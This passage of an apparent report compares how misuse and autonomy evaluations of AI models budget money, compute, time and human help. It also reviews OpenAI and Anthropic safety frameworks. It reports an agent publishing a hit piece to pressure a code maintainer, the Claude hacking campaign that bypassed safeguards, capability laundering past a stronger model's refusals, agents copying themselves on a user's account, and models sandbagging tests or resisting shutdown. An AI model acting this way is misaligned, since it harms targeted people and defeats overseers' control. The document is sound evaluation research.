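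The argument so far has concerned what the user and the model can actually do, which a failed test does not establish. Sunehag (2026) explains why in *From Grind to Grasp*, a Google DeepMind preprint. One successful run proves that a system can do a task within a given amount of work. Proving that the task needs more work requires showing that no run within that limit would succeed, but testers can try only a few of the possible plans.

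Sunehag calls a stand-in test *complete* if any attempt that achieves the real goal would also pass the test. If no permitted attempt can pass a complete test within the budget, none can achieve the real goal within it either. Renting a server is not a complete test of replication, since an agent might break into one instead.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a task requires a specialist model that costs $40,000 to train. The general model can do everything else, including managing the training, as long as someone pays. The sums below are what is left after running costs.

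A novice has $5,000 and can't pay for the training. A criminal group has $1 million and can. An agent acting alone starts with $1,000 and nets 4% a day, or $40 on the first day. If it sets the $40 aside every day and keeps working with the original $1,000, it will have $40,000 after 975 days. If it reinvests its profits, so that each day's 4% applies to a larger sum, it will get there in about 94 days:

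$$t = \frac{\ln 40}{\ln 1.04} \approx 94$$

Suppose also that someone will shut the agent down after 180 days. The table shows what each actor would have by then if it spent nothing on the specialist.

| Actor | Money at the start | Money after 180 days | Can it pay for the specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | $5,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Criminal group | $1 million | $1 million | Yes, at once |
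| Agent that sets its profits aside | $1,000 | $8,200 | No |
| Agent that reinvests | $1,000 | About $1.16 million | Yes, after about 94 days |
| Agent that loses 1% a day | $1,000 | About $164 | No |

Whether the agent can do the task within the time limit therefore depends on whether it reinvests. The reinvesting agent would have about 86 days left to train and use the specialist. An agent that loses money never reaches $40,000.

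A small change in the daily profit can also change the answer. At 2% a day, a reinvesting agent needs about 186 days and just misses the deadline. No agent could keep up 4% a day for long, since it would have about $1.65 billion after a year of reinvesting. An evaluator who measured a 4% daily profit over one week would have little basis for assuming it would last six months.

Both profitable agents end up with more money than the novice, although they start with a fifth as much. The agent that sets its profits aside passes the novice's $5,000 after 100 days, and the one that reinvests passes it after about 41. So if an evaluator has shown that the novice can't do the task, that result applies to the reinvesting agent for only about 41 days, because after that the agent has more money than the novice was allowed.

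The group's budget covers the reinvesting agent for about 176 days. But the group can do the task, so its result doesn't show that the agent can't. The evaluator still has to find out whether the agent can make the money itself.

The example fixes the novice's budget at $5,000, but a real novice could increase it. If the same agent invested the money for them at 4% a day, they would have $40,000 after about 53 days. To allow for this, an evaluator should set the novice's budget at the most they could have by the deadline, including profits. Published misuse tests tend to use a fixed allowance of GPU-hours or dollars, which makes more sense for an attack that takes an afternoon than for one that takes months.

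### The bounded adversary in cryptography

Cryptographers already use one definition of an adversary for every kind of attacker. In a course text, Bellare and Rogaway describe the adversary as a model of "the source of all possible threats". The adversary could be a person, an intelligence agency or a computer program, and the security proof would be the same. *Cryptology* (Villar, 2024), a set of university lecture notes, defines perfect security as security against an adversary with unlimited resources. Cryptographers can achieve this in only a few cases. Computational security limits the adversary's running time, memory and probability of success.

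For example, a 128-bit encryption key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would have roughly a one in $10^{19}$ chance of finding the right one within a year. An inability claim should include the task, the resources, the time and the probability, as this one does.

It also holds for an adversary that acquires resources as it goes. The reinvesting agent in the example multiplied its money by about 1,160 in 180 days. Spending all of that money on guessing keys would help it about as much as shortening the key by ten bits, and its chance of success would still be negligible. Cryptographers can leave a margin this large because every extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it, but AI developers can't set the price of training a dangerous specialist. In the example, that price lay between the novice's budget and the group's, so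 how each actor got its money mattered a great deal.

Cryptographers also have better grounds for claiming that no attack can succeed with fewer resources. Their proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and mathematicians have often spent decades trying to solve it. AI evaluators have no comparable support for their claims, because a new prompt or better agent software can greatly reduce the resources a task requires within weeks of a model's release. Evaluators can therefore state their claims in the same form as cryptographers, but not with the same confidence.

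### Two recent preprints

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, defines a language model's capability relative to a budget. Liu is the sole author and a master's student at a school of astronomy and space science. The paper surrounds a fairly simple idea with very dense notation, and many of its theorems concern idealised systems, so it would be unwise to rest much on them. But the basic definition is clear and doesn't depend on the theorems. Liu starts with the set $\mathcal{D}$ of all the decision rules that a system could in principle carry out, and then keeps those that cost no more than the budget $s$:

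$$\mathcal{F}_s = \{ d \in \mathcal{D} : c(d) \le s \}$$

In a small example from the paper, a newer system is more capable than an older one with unlimited resources but less capable at the given budget. Both have to say whether two bits are different. The older system can see only one of the bits and always answers "the same", so it is right half the time. The newer system can see both and could always be right with unlimited resources, but the only rule it can carry out at the given budget gives the wrong answer every time.

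Liu has the evaluator declare the budget independently of the systems being evaluated. This suits misuse, where the evaluator decides what the imagined attacker can spend, but not an agent that earns money, because the agent's own actions affect its budget.

Sunehag's single-author preprint develops the idea further. It measures a budget in *work*, which for a language model is mostly computation. The *reliable work budget* is the least work a system needs to reach a required probability of success. Suppose one model succeeds in 10% of its attempts and another in 40%. To be at least 90% sure of success, the weaker model needs 22 attempts and the stronger one needs 5. This is close to the misuse rule above, with work as the only resource the user uses up.

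Sunehag sets a separate limit on the information that a system receives with the task. A program that finds a 20-bit code by testing every possibility in order needs 1,048,576 tests if the correct code comes last. If someone tells it the first ten bits, it needs only 1,024. The hint takes seconds to give and shortens the search as much as a computer about a thousand times as fast would. An evaluator who limits compute but not hints could therefore badly misjudge what a system can do without help.

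The framework also separates the work of using a capability from the work of getting it, which Sunehag calls *acquisition depth*. A chess program can look up the best move in a table of endgames almost instantly, but building the table takes a huge amount of computation. Similarly, if someone published the $40,000 specialist, the training cost would no longer keep the task out of reach of the novice or the agents.

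In Sunehag's framework, an agent can use part of its work budget to make notes or programs that reduce the work of later tasks. But the comparisons take that budget as given. They would need an extra rule, like the one for $G_t$ above, to cover an agent that earns money and uses it to rent more computing power.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Philosophers have studied what it means to say that someone can do something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this work to AI. They think machine-learning researchers mostly rely on a simple definition, in which a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions, including the prompt and the method of choosing each word of the output. Harding and Sharadin consider this definition flawed because a model can be right by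 coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct but the model hasn't added anything.

Their own definition is, roughly, that a model can do something if, under some conditions, it would reliably succeed when it tried. "Trying" means that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, and doesn't require the model to have a will. One way to check is to see whether the answer changes when a number in the question changes, say from 23 to 24, but stays the same when the question is only reworded.

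This condition is too strict for misuse. A criminal doesn't care whether a model worked out how to write malware or copied it from its training data. Harding and Sharadin accept that even a single instance of some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, may be a concern. The condition is more useful for autonomy. An agent that has memorised the steps for opening one cloud account may get stuck when the provider changes its form, so testers should vary the form before they conclude that the agent can open accounts.

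Harding and Sharadin's definition doesn't limit the resources that the background conditions may require. A model has the ability whether finding the right prompt takes a minute or a million dollars of searching. They suggest that the compute needed to fine-tune a model for a task could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. But they count the fine-tuned version as a different model, so their definition doesn't directly cover what an attacker could do by modifying the original.

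A budget also helps with a difficulty they discuss. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. Under the misuse rule, the answer depends on the user. The model can't produce hate speech for a user who can only send prompts, but it may be able to for one who has the weights and enough GPU time to undo the training.

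The misuse rule covers what people can do with a model, a question that Harding and Sharadin leave to another paper. They note that inexperienced programmers might be able to use a model to create malware even if the model can't create malware itself. A definition of what a model can do can't settle such cases alone, because part of the ability belongs to the user.

### Whether the two should share a definition

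A shared definition would make published claims easier to compare. Suppose one developer reports that its model can't help a novice who has $5,000 complete a dangerous task. Another reports that its model, starting with $1,000, can't complete the task alone in a week. Both claims may be true, but readers couldn't easily tell which model is safer. If both developers stated the task, resources, time and probability in the same form, readers could see how much the claims overlap. The prompts and tools could still differ. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions in which it does best, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

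A common form would also help evaluators notice gaps between tests. In the example, one team could show that the novice can't afford the specialist, and another could show that the agent can't afford the specialist within a week. Both would be right, but the agent might be able to afford the specialist after three months. Separate definitions make this easy to miss, because the misuse team has no reason to ask about income and the autonomy team may choose a time limit for convenience.

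One argument for separate definitions is that users and AI systems have different kinds of resources. A passport, a login and ten years in a laboratory don't belong on the same scale, and keeping the budget as a list avoids converting them all into dollars. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) goes further by describing a system by the resources it uses, how it uses them and what information it has. Letting a system look at an answer key changes its information, even if looking uses almost none of its budget.

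But a list of resources can leave evaluators unable to rank two actors. A criminal group may have more money than an agent inside a company, while the agent has better access. Each budget then includes something the other lacks, so one test isn't enough for both actors. This objection is largely right, and it means that sharing a definition will often save evaluators no work. But it doesn't mean they need two definitions. They can at least use the list to identify which resource prevents a misuse result from applying to the agent.

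Another objection is that misuse concerns what a user could do with a model, while autonomy concerns what a system would choose to do. An agent might be able to reinvest its profits but choose not to. Under the autonomy rule above, an agent that always sets its money aside can't pay for the specialist in time. That seems too generous to the developer if one extra sentence in the prompt would make the agent reinvest.

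Part of the answer is to keep goals out of the definition, as inability claims already do. Harding and Sharadin make a similar separation when they argue that safety training mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and has little effect on its chance of success when it tries. The choice of plan is harder to handle, because choosing well is a skill. A cautious evaluator could run the agent many times with different prompts and count the best plan it finds. This brings the autonomy rule closer to the misuse rule, but the agent still has to find the plan itself and supply the resources for it.

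A symbolic definition can also make guesses look like measurements. In the example, the difference between 2% and 4% a day decided whether the agent could do the task within 180 days, but nobody has measured an agent's profits over six months well enough to tell those figures apart. A developer could choose whichever figure suited it and publish an exact claim. Vague words such as "substantial resources" are no better, because they rest on the same guess and make it harder to challenge.

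Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting results across a range of budgets, as Wei and colleagues do for an attacker's computing power. For an agent acting alone, they could also report the lowest daily profit that would change their conclusion, which is about 2.1% in the example. Other researchers could then look for agents that earn more than that, without agreeing on what a typical agent earns.

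## Cases in which human and AI resources mix

The misuse rule gives a user a spending limit, and the autonomy rule lets an AI system spend only what it started with or has obtained. Many realistic scenarios involve both. A person might give an agent money and leave it to earn more, or an agent might pay a stranger to collect a parcel. In these cases, evaluators can easily count the same resource twice or leave it out of both budgets.

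| Case | Who chose the goal | Who paid | Who acted | Budget rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person launches an agent and leaves it alone | The person, unless the agent departs from it | The person, then perhaps the agent from its earnings | The agent | Misuse if the person wants the harm, otherwise autonomy |
| An agent gets people to help it | The agent, or the user it works for | The agent, its user or the people it deceives | The agent and its helpers | Autonomy if the goal is the agent's, misuse if it is the user's |
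| A start-up publishes a retrained model | A later user | The start-up for the training, the user for the rest | The user and the model | Misuse, with free access to the retrained model |
| A weaker model consults a stronger one | The user | The user | Both models | Misuse, with an account for the stronger model |
| An agent runs on someone else's model account | The agent | The account's owner | The agent | Autonomy, with the account as starting access |

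### An agent that its operator leaves alone

A *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent* (HACCA) would be able to run a hacking campaign for weeks or months without human supervision. At a minimum, it would match what about ten experienced hackers could do with several months and up to $1 million. To operate entirely on its own, it would have to maintain servers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and compute, avoid shutdown and improve its own software. A human operator could do some of this work, for example by renting the servers before the launch and replacing them if a provider closes the account.

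Every payment a criminal operator makes gives investigators another way to trace them, so the operator may prefer the agent to find its own servers and money. A misuse evaluator therefore can't assume that the human supplies all the resources.

If the operator wants the harm, the misuse rule applies even if they ignore the agent for six months. The operator's budget is what they gave the agent plus what it could obtain for them by the deadline. At the GPU prices used earlier, 100 H100s cost between $6,000 and $7,200 a day, so $1 million would pay for about five months. If the agent earned half its running costs, the money would last about ten months, and a fixed limit of $1 million would leave out the additional five months of computing.

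*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a real campaign that comes fairly close to this. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude against thirty targets and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did most of the work autonomously, but the hackers had chosen the goal, bypassed Claude's safeguards and set up the attack software. This was therefore misuse, and the hackers' resources belong in the budget.

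Other operators want something harmless. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for Matplotlib, a charting library he helps maintain. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The Decoder reports that the operator later came forward anonymously and said he had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. He had given it a virtual machine, its own accounts and models from several providers, but said he neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared.

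If this is true, there was no malicious user, so the autonomy rule applies and everything he provided was starting access. If he did ask for the article, this was a case of misuse, and the same machine and accounts were resources he supplied. An investigator may never find out which it was, but an evaluator writes the scenario and can decide what the operator wants.

An agent can also change goals partway through. A criminal's agent might keep some of the money it steals and secretly rent a server for itself. The misuse rule covers what the agent does for the criminal, but the evaluator needs a second scenario under the autonomy rule for what it does on its own server.

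### People who help an agent

An AI system can't do physical tasks or show identification itself, but it may be able to get help from people who can. On the website RentAHuman, agents can hire people and pay them in cryptocurrency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some early jobs, including holding up a sign in a crowded place for $100 and collecting a registered package from a post office. The Decoder thinks the site is probably a gimmick.

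People who want work on RentAHuman greatly outnumber the agents offering it. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* gives the site's own early figures of more than 160,000 people signed up and 81 agents posting jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 public listings in total on 20 February 2026, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. If those figures are roughly right, an agent with money would have little trouble finding people to do simple errands.

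*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Accounts that the site labels as agents or bots asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks in 75.0% of their listings, compared with 55.3% for accounts labelled human. This fits the idea that agents hire people mainly for things that software can't do. But the sample was not random, and the labels don't show whether a person told the agent what to post.

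Evaluators have to decide whether such help is a supplied resource or an acquired one. If they went by who owned the resource, almost nothing would count as acquired, because people and their companies own nearly all the money, computers and identity documents in the world. If they went by whether the helper agreed, they would treat a bribed employee who knowingly hands over a password differently from a deceived one who thinks they are helping the IT department, even though the agent gets the same password from both.

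A better test is whose decision began the transfer. If the agent decided to approach the employee, the password is an acquired resource, whether the agent used a bribe, an argument or a lie. If a user told the agent to get the password, it belongs in the user's budget. If the employee offered it unprompted, it is a supplied resource. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an Alignment Forum post from March 2026, mentions a developer who would like to build and release agents that copy themselves. Servers from that developer would be supplied resources, because no agent had to ask for them.

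English criminal law traces responsibility in a similar way. An *innocent agent* is a person who carries out the act of a crime without knowing what they are involved in. In an old case that Krook discusses, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. The law is harder to apply when an AI system takes Saunders's place. Krook points out that an AI system can't have criminal intent, so if it hires unwitting people to carry out a crime that its user never wanted, perhaps nobody is guilty. A resource budget can be applied even then, because it requires only a record of who first asked for the help.

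Whether a resource is supplied or acquired determines what evaluators may give the agent in a test. They can provide supplied resources at the start, but the agent has to show that it can get acquired resources itself. A small test can easily miss this ability. If one person in 2,000 would agree to help, an agent that contacts 10,000 people can expect about five helpers, but a test with 20 people has only a 1% chance of finding even one.

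Krook notes that an agent can hire someone through Fiverr or Upwork only once a user has given it a credit card or a login. The card then counts as part of the agent's starting access, and the labour counts as a resource it acquires. An evaluator who credits the agent with an errand that costs $100 must also subtract $100 from the money available on the card.

### A start-up that does the expensive work

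A malicious user may not have to pay for the hardest part of a task. In METR's example, a biology start-up with a legitimate purpose pays to retrain gpt-oss and then releases the new weights. Someone else could download them, choose a harmful goal and pay only to run the model.

Such a start-up might have better data as well as more money than the adversary in OpenAI's tests. Its years of unpublished laboratory results could be more useful for training than anything a criminal group could collect.

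The misuse rule applies because the person who causes the harm is a user. The evaluator should add the retrained model to what the user can access, but not add the cost of retraining to the user's budget. Suppose the retraining cost $2 million and a novice has $5,000. A budget of $2,005,000 would also let the novice hire staff and equip a laboratory, which the start-up did not offer to anyone. If the novice had $5,000 and only the original model, they would lack the retrained model, which anybody can download.

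OpenAI couldn't have tested the start-up's model before it existed. It could have estimated the result by giving its own researchers the budget and data of a well-funded biology company, but the start-up would be better placed to test the model, because it has the finished version and knows what went into it. OpenAI's claim about the original gpt-oss might still be true after the start-up's release, but it would be much less informative about what people could do.

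An AI system acting alone could also download the retrained model, so the model belongs in both the misuse and autonomy budgets. The two budgets describe separate scenarios and nobody adds them together, so including the model in both isn't double counting.

### A weaker model that consults a stronger one

Developers mostly test their models one at a time, but a user can combine models from different companies. The Microsoft study *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gave harmful tasks to weaker models that run on the user's own computers and had no safety training left. These models could ask a stronger model for help through an ordinary account, with the provider's safeguards still in place. The researchers call this *capability laundering*, because the stronger model helps with tasks it would refuse if it saw them whole.

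The cybersecurity experiment measured the effect by counting how many tasks the weaker model could solve with help. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses vulnerabilities in real software projects. Each task met three conditions: the stronger model could solve it within three attempts, the stronger model refused it under a strict safety prompt, and the weaker model failed it three times with the same supporting software but no help.

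| Weaker model | Tasks | Solved with help from GPT-5.5 | Solved with help from Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Cybench | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Cybench | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemma-4-31B | BountyBench | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | BountyBench | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |

To benefit from access to a strong model, the weaker model had to identify what it was missing and use the strong model's answer correctly, and some models could hardly do this.

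Some of the successes could be luck. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail three times in a row about half the time, and will then have a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three more attempts. Russinovich and colleagues reasonably describe the strict prompt as conservative, since the help worked despite a tighter policy than the provider's own, but an attacker wouldn't add such a prompt. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the Cybench challenges that Kassianik and colleagues gave it directly, so on some of these tasks an attacker might gain little from the weaker model.

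In biology, a language model graded written plans for eight steps of a hypothetical attack on a scale of 0 to 100. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the supporting software, and 83.1 when it could also consult GPT-5.5. Of the 20.8-point rise, 13.0 points came from the software and only 7.8 from consulting the stronger model, though the paper's summary attributes all of it to consultation. Higher marks for a written plan also don't show that anyone could carry it out, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests.

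The user chose the goal and pays for both models, so the misuse rule applies. An evaluator of the weaker model should include an account with the strongest models on sale among the user's supplied resources. Otherwise, one developer can correctly report that its model is unable to do the task and the other that its model refuses, and neither test would show that a user with both models can get it done. Evaluators should use the 7.8 points to measure how much the stronger model adds, because anyone with the weaker model could have the software without the stronger model.

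### An agent on someone else's account

An agent that calls a model over the internet doesn't need a machine large enough to run the weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents built on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a long-running assistant. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much.

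In the post's example, Alice creates an agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login at a hosting company to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there and copies its text files across, which creates a second BobClaw. Alice chose the goal and pays for both agents, so nothing has gone wrong. The greater concern in the post is agents that copy themselves when their owner has stopped paying attention or can no longer control them.

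If Alice did not want the copy, the autonomy rule applies, and her accounts count as the access BobClaw starts with. It can spend only up to her limits, and only until she or the provider closes the accounts. BobClaw needs only a cheap or free server and pays for tokens as it uses them, so it could keep running on much less than the $500 a day that a self-hosted system might need. The company that runs its model could cut it off, but according to the post, BobClaw could switch to another provider or, as open-weight models improve, to one of those.

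*Persona self-replication experiment* tested moving an agent's character between models. A character running on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o directed its own replication onto ordinary GPT-4o, and then onto Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The original struggled to tell the copy from itself. The result is evidence that a character can survive a change of model, but not that it could get access to the new model by itself, since the experimenters had set all this up.

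When copies of an AI system share an account, an evaluator may count the same money more than once. If Alice's account has $200 left and BobClaw spends $10 a day on tokens, BobClaw can run for 20 days, but ten copies would use up the money in two. An evaluator who lists the account as starting access for each copy would credit the ten copies with $2,000 in total, although they share only $200.

AISI's RepliBench also covers agents that don't hold their own weights. For such agents, *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends testing separately whether an agent can build a hosting service that is hard to shut down, and whether it can open an account on an existing one, pay for it and keep running there for a week. An agent might pass only the second test, but that could be enough if a person had already built the service for profit. As with the start-up's model, the evaluator should count the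 finished service among the resources the agent can access, but leave out what it cost to build.

### Keeping the accounts

Every scenario needs a fixed starting moment, because whether money counts as supplied, acquired or part of starting access depends on when the evaluator begins to count. Suppose a user gives an agent $10,000. Over 60 days the agent spends $7,000 and earns $4,000, which leaves it with $7,000. It then abandons the user's goal for one of its own. In a misuse scenario that starts on the first day, the user supplied $10,000 and the agent acquired $4,000. In an autonomy scenario that starts on day 60, the agent has $7,000 of starting access and has acquired nothing. Adding the earlier earnings to the $7,000 would count $4,000 twice. Starting the agent with nothing because the money was originally the user's would leave out the $7,000 it has.

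Evaluators should also record, for each resource, who first decided that the agent would have it, when it became available, what the agent gave up for it, and who can take it away. Who can take it away often determines how long the agent will have it. An agent may get the same number of tokens from its user's account as from a stolen key, but the key's owner will cancel the key as soon as they notice the theft, while the user may be happy to keep paying.

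Many mixed cases need no new test if evaluators have kept good records. Evaluators can count the start-up's model and the stronger consultant in an ordinary misuse budget, and Alice's account in an ordinary autonomy budget. If the actor has already failed a test with at least as much of every resource, they can rely on that result under the conditions described earlier.

A human and an AI system working together can sometimes raise more money than the sum of what each could raise alone. In the earlier example of the $40,000 specialist, the novice had $5,000 and the agent that set its profits aside had $8,200 after 180 days, for a total of $13,200. If the novice instead gives the agent the $5,000 on the first day, the agent can work with $6,000 rather than $1,000 and earn $240 a day at the same 4%. It would then have $40,000 after about 142 days, leaving 38 days to train and use the specialist.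 A misuse test with a fixed allowance of $5,000 would miss this possibility, as would an autonomy test that starts with $1,000.

The example assumes that an agent with six times as much money earns six times as much, which may not be true of real work. To find out, evaluators would have to give the agent the user's resources at the start and let it obtain more. Someone playing the user could step in as often as a real user would, to show a passport or correct a mistake, and the evaluators would record the hours this took.

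Evaluators can't test every combination of user and agent, so they should first compare why each failed alone. If the user failed for lack of a login that the agent could steal, and the agent failed for lack of money that the user has, evaluators should test the two together. If both failed because they had no laboratory, and their combined money couldn't buy one, a joint test is unlikely to change the result.

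## What company frameworks and regulators tell evaluators to assume

Evaluators seldom set a budget from scratch. A developer's safety framework usually names the people and the kinds of AI behaviour that its tests should cover, and some developers write their frameworks partly to comply with the law. Most frameworks describe malicious users in some detail but give much less detail about what an AI system acting alone could use. They hardly ever limit what either may spend.

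### Novices, experts and tools at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for what a model might help someone do and what it might do on its own. It tracks three areas closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

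OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry concerns help with known threats. For this threshold, OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

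These definitions specify the user's skill but not the rest of the budget. A novice with a biology degree might have $500 or $500,000, and a weekend or two years. Hong and colleagues had to fill in these details for their trial, and they chose an equipped laboratory and 39 sessions. The second route to Critical doesn't specify who buys the equipment and connects the model to it, so an evaluator could place it under either threat model.

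OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds don't specify an actor. A model is Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. OpenAI sets no limit on time, tokens or attempts. Suppose a model finds such a flaw once in every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs $100. A flaw would then cost about $100,000 on average. The threshold doesn't distinguish between a state, which could easily afford that, and an agent with $1,000, which could not.

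The self-improvement threshold does include a time limit. One sign that a model has reached Critical is that it produces a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example. It doesn't state how much compute the model may use, but presumably the model would run on OpenAI's own clusters. A copy that had left the company and was renting one GPU might be just as skilled but make very little progress.

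### Testing rules written for an attacker

Under the elicitation rules in section 3.1 of OpenAI's framework, tests should approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract. Evaluators use the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best agent software available. They adjust these measures to the access they expect users to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI will release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound because people may find better techniques later.

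The framework has no equivalent rule for a model acting alone, although OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models as two of the main ways harm could occur. The attacker rule about removing refusals makes sense in both cases, but the one about adding the best agent software is harder to justify if the model would have to write that software itself. If a model deliberately does badly in tests, OpenAI tells evaluators to work around the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

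Under Section 3.2, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and also agents it uses only internally if they are a substantial advance. It retests an existing model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features. These changes could all give users more resources, but an agent inside the company might gain just as much from a login to a new internal system. The rule is broad enough to cover that, but only if someone recognises that an ordinary change of permissions is significant.

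The framework also lists claims that OpenAI could make about a misaligned model, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously and that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm. The first is an inability claim and the second concerns starting access, so together they come close to the autonomy rule. But OpenAI doesn't specify how long the agent may run or how sure the company has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, similarly complains that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance.

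### Replication "at its own initiative"

OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation as a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether someone instructs the model to do this or the model does it "at its own initiative". OpenAI puts this ability in a research category, which means OpenAI is still working out the threat model and has not set High or Critical thresholds.

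The definition covers both instructed and uninstructed replication, so it doesn't separate the user's budget from the model's own. A user who tells a model to copy itself can also rent the server. A model that copies itself using a user's $10,000 and one that starts with nothing could both meet the definition, though the second has done something much harder.

The definition also leaves out replication that uses abilities from the tracked areas. An agent that breaks into other people's computers to run its copies, as the agents in Air and colleagues' study did, would therefore seem to fall under cybersecurity. The cybersecurity thresholds measure whether a model can break in, but not whether it can then run anything on the machine, which one of the models in that study never managed. An evaluator would need results from both categories to know whether an agent could support itself.

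OpenAI (2026) gave more detail in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. In the middle tier for cyberattacks, the actors are small organisations that get substantial help from a model. The top tier for loss of control gives the example of a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This example describes acquired resources well, and it includes the people trying to stop the model.

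However, the example belongs to a tier for models that are better than the best human experts at most complex projects. An agent could probably support itself long before it reached that level, since it can choose work that suits it. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

The same document counts autonomous conduct as loss of control if the same conduct by a human would be theft or extortion. In a resource budget, stolen money is a means to some later harm, but under this definition a large enough theft can itself be the harm. A test that ends once the agent has the money can therefore still detect harm.

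### The new version that OpenAI promised

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned a framework in preparation that would codify how the company argues that a training run is safe. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version of the Preparedness Framework among the posts dated between 7 October and 9 November. Version 2 therefore seems to be still in force, though OpenAI may have changed how it applies the rules internally.

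OpenAI applied its existing thresholds to its Astra model that summer. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that "with the right tools and access", the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This explanation fits both threat models only because it leaves out where the tools and access come from. A criminal could supply them, or an AI agent could already have them from its job.

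The August announcement also illustrates OpenAI's approach to safety margins. According to the governance framework, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule out that it has, even without direct evidence. This precaution is sensible and puts the burden of proof on the developer, but outsiders can't use it to determine how close a model is to the threshold. OpenAI may rule out a crossing both for a model that would become dangerous with twice the tested compute and for one that would need 100 times as much.

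### Anthropic's realistic attacker

Anthropic used to state its assumption about resources in general terms. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required researchers to show that, with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers, they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from a model. They had to test versions without safety training and consider what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning, agent software and expert prompting. Anthropic applied the same rule to its thresholds for automated AI research, so evaluators had to imagine an attacker to decide how hard to test, even though the danger might come from the system itself.

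Evaluators didn't always meet even a general standard. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to the policy that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model.

According to the same entry, the first version of the policy had a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model should still be below the threshold if developers scaled up its training by a factor of six. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer. It explained that its techniques could not predict this confidently, and changed the policy to reflect that. A margin in training scale would also have been hard to convert into a budget for an attacker or an agent.

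### Anthropic's thresholds since 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, has four thresholds:

- A model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model significantly helps stronger actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.
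- AI systems that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI systems can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

Anthropic has since revised some of this wording. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new weapons in May, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research.

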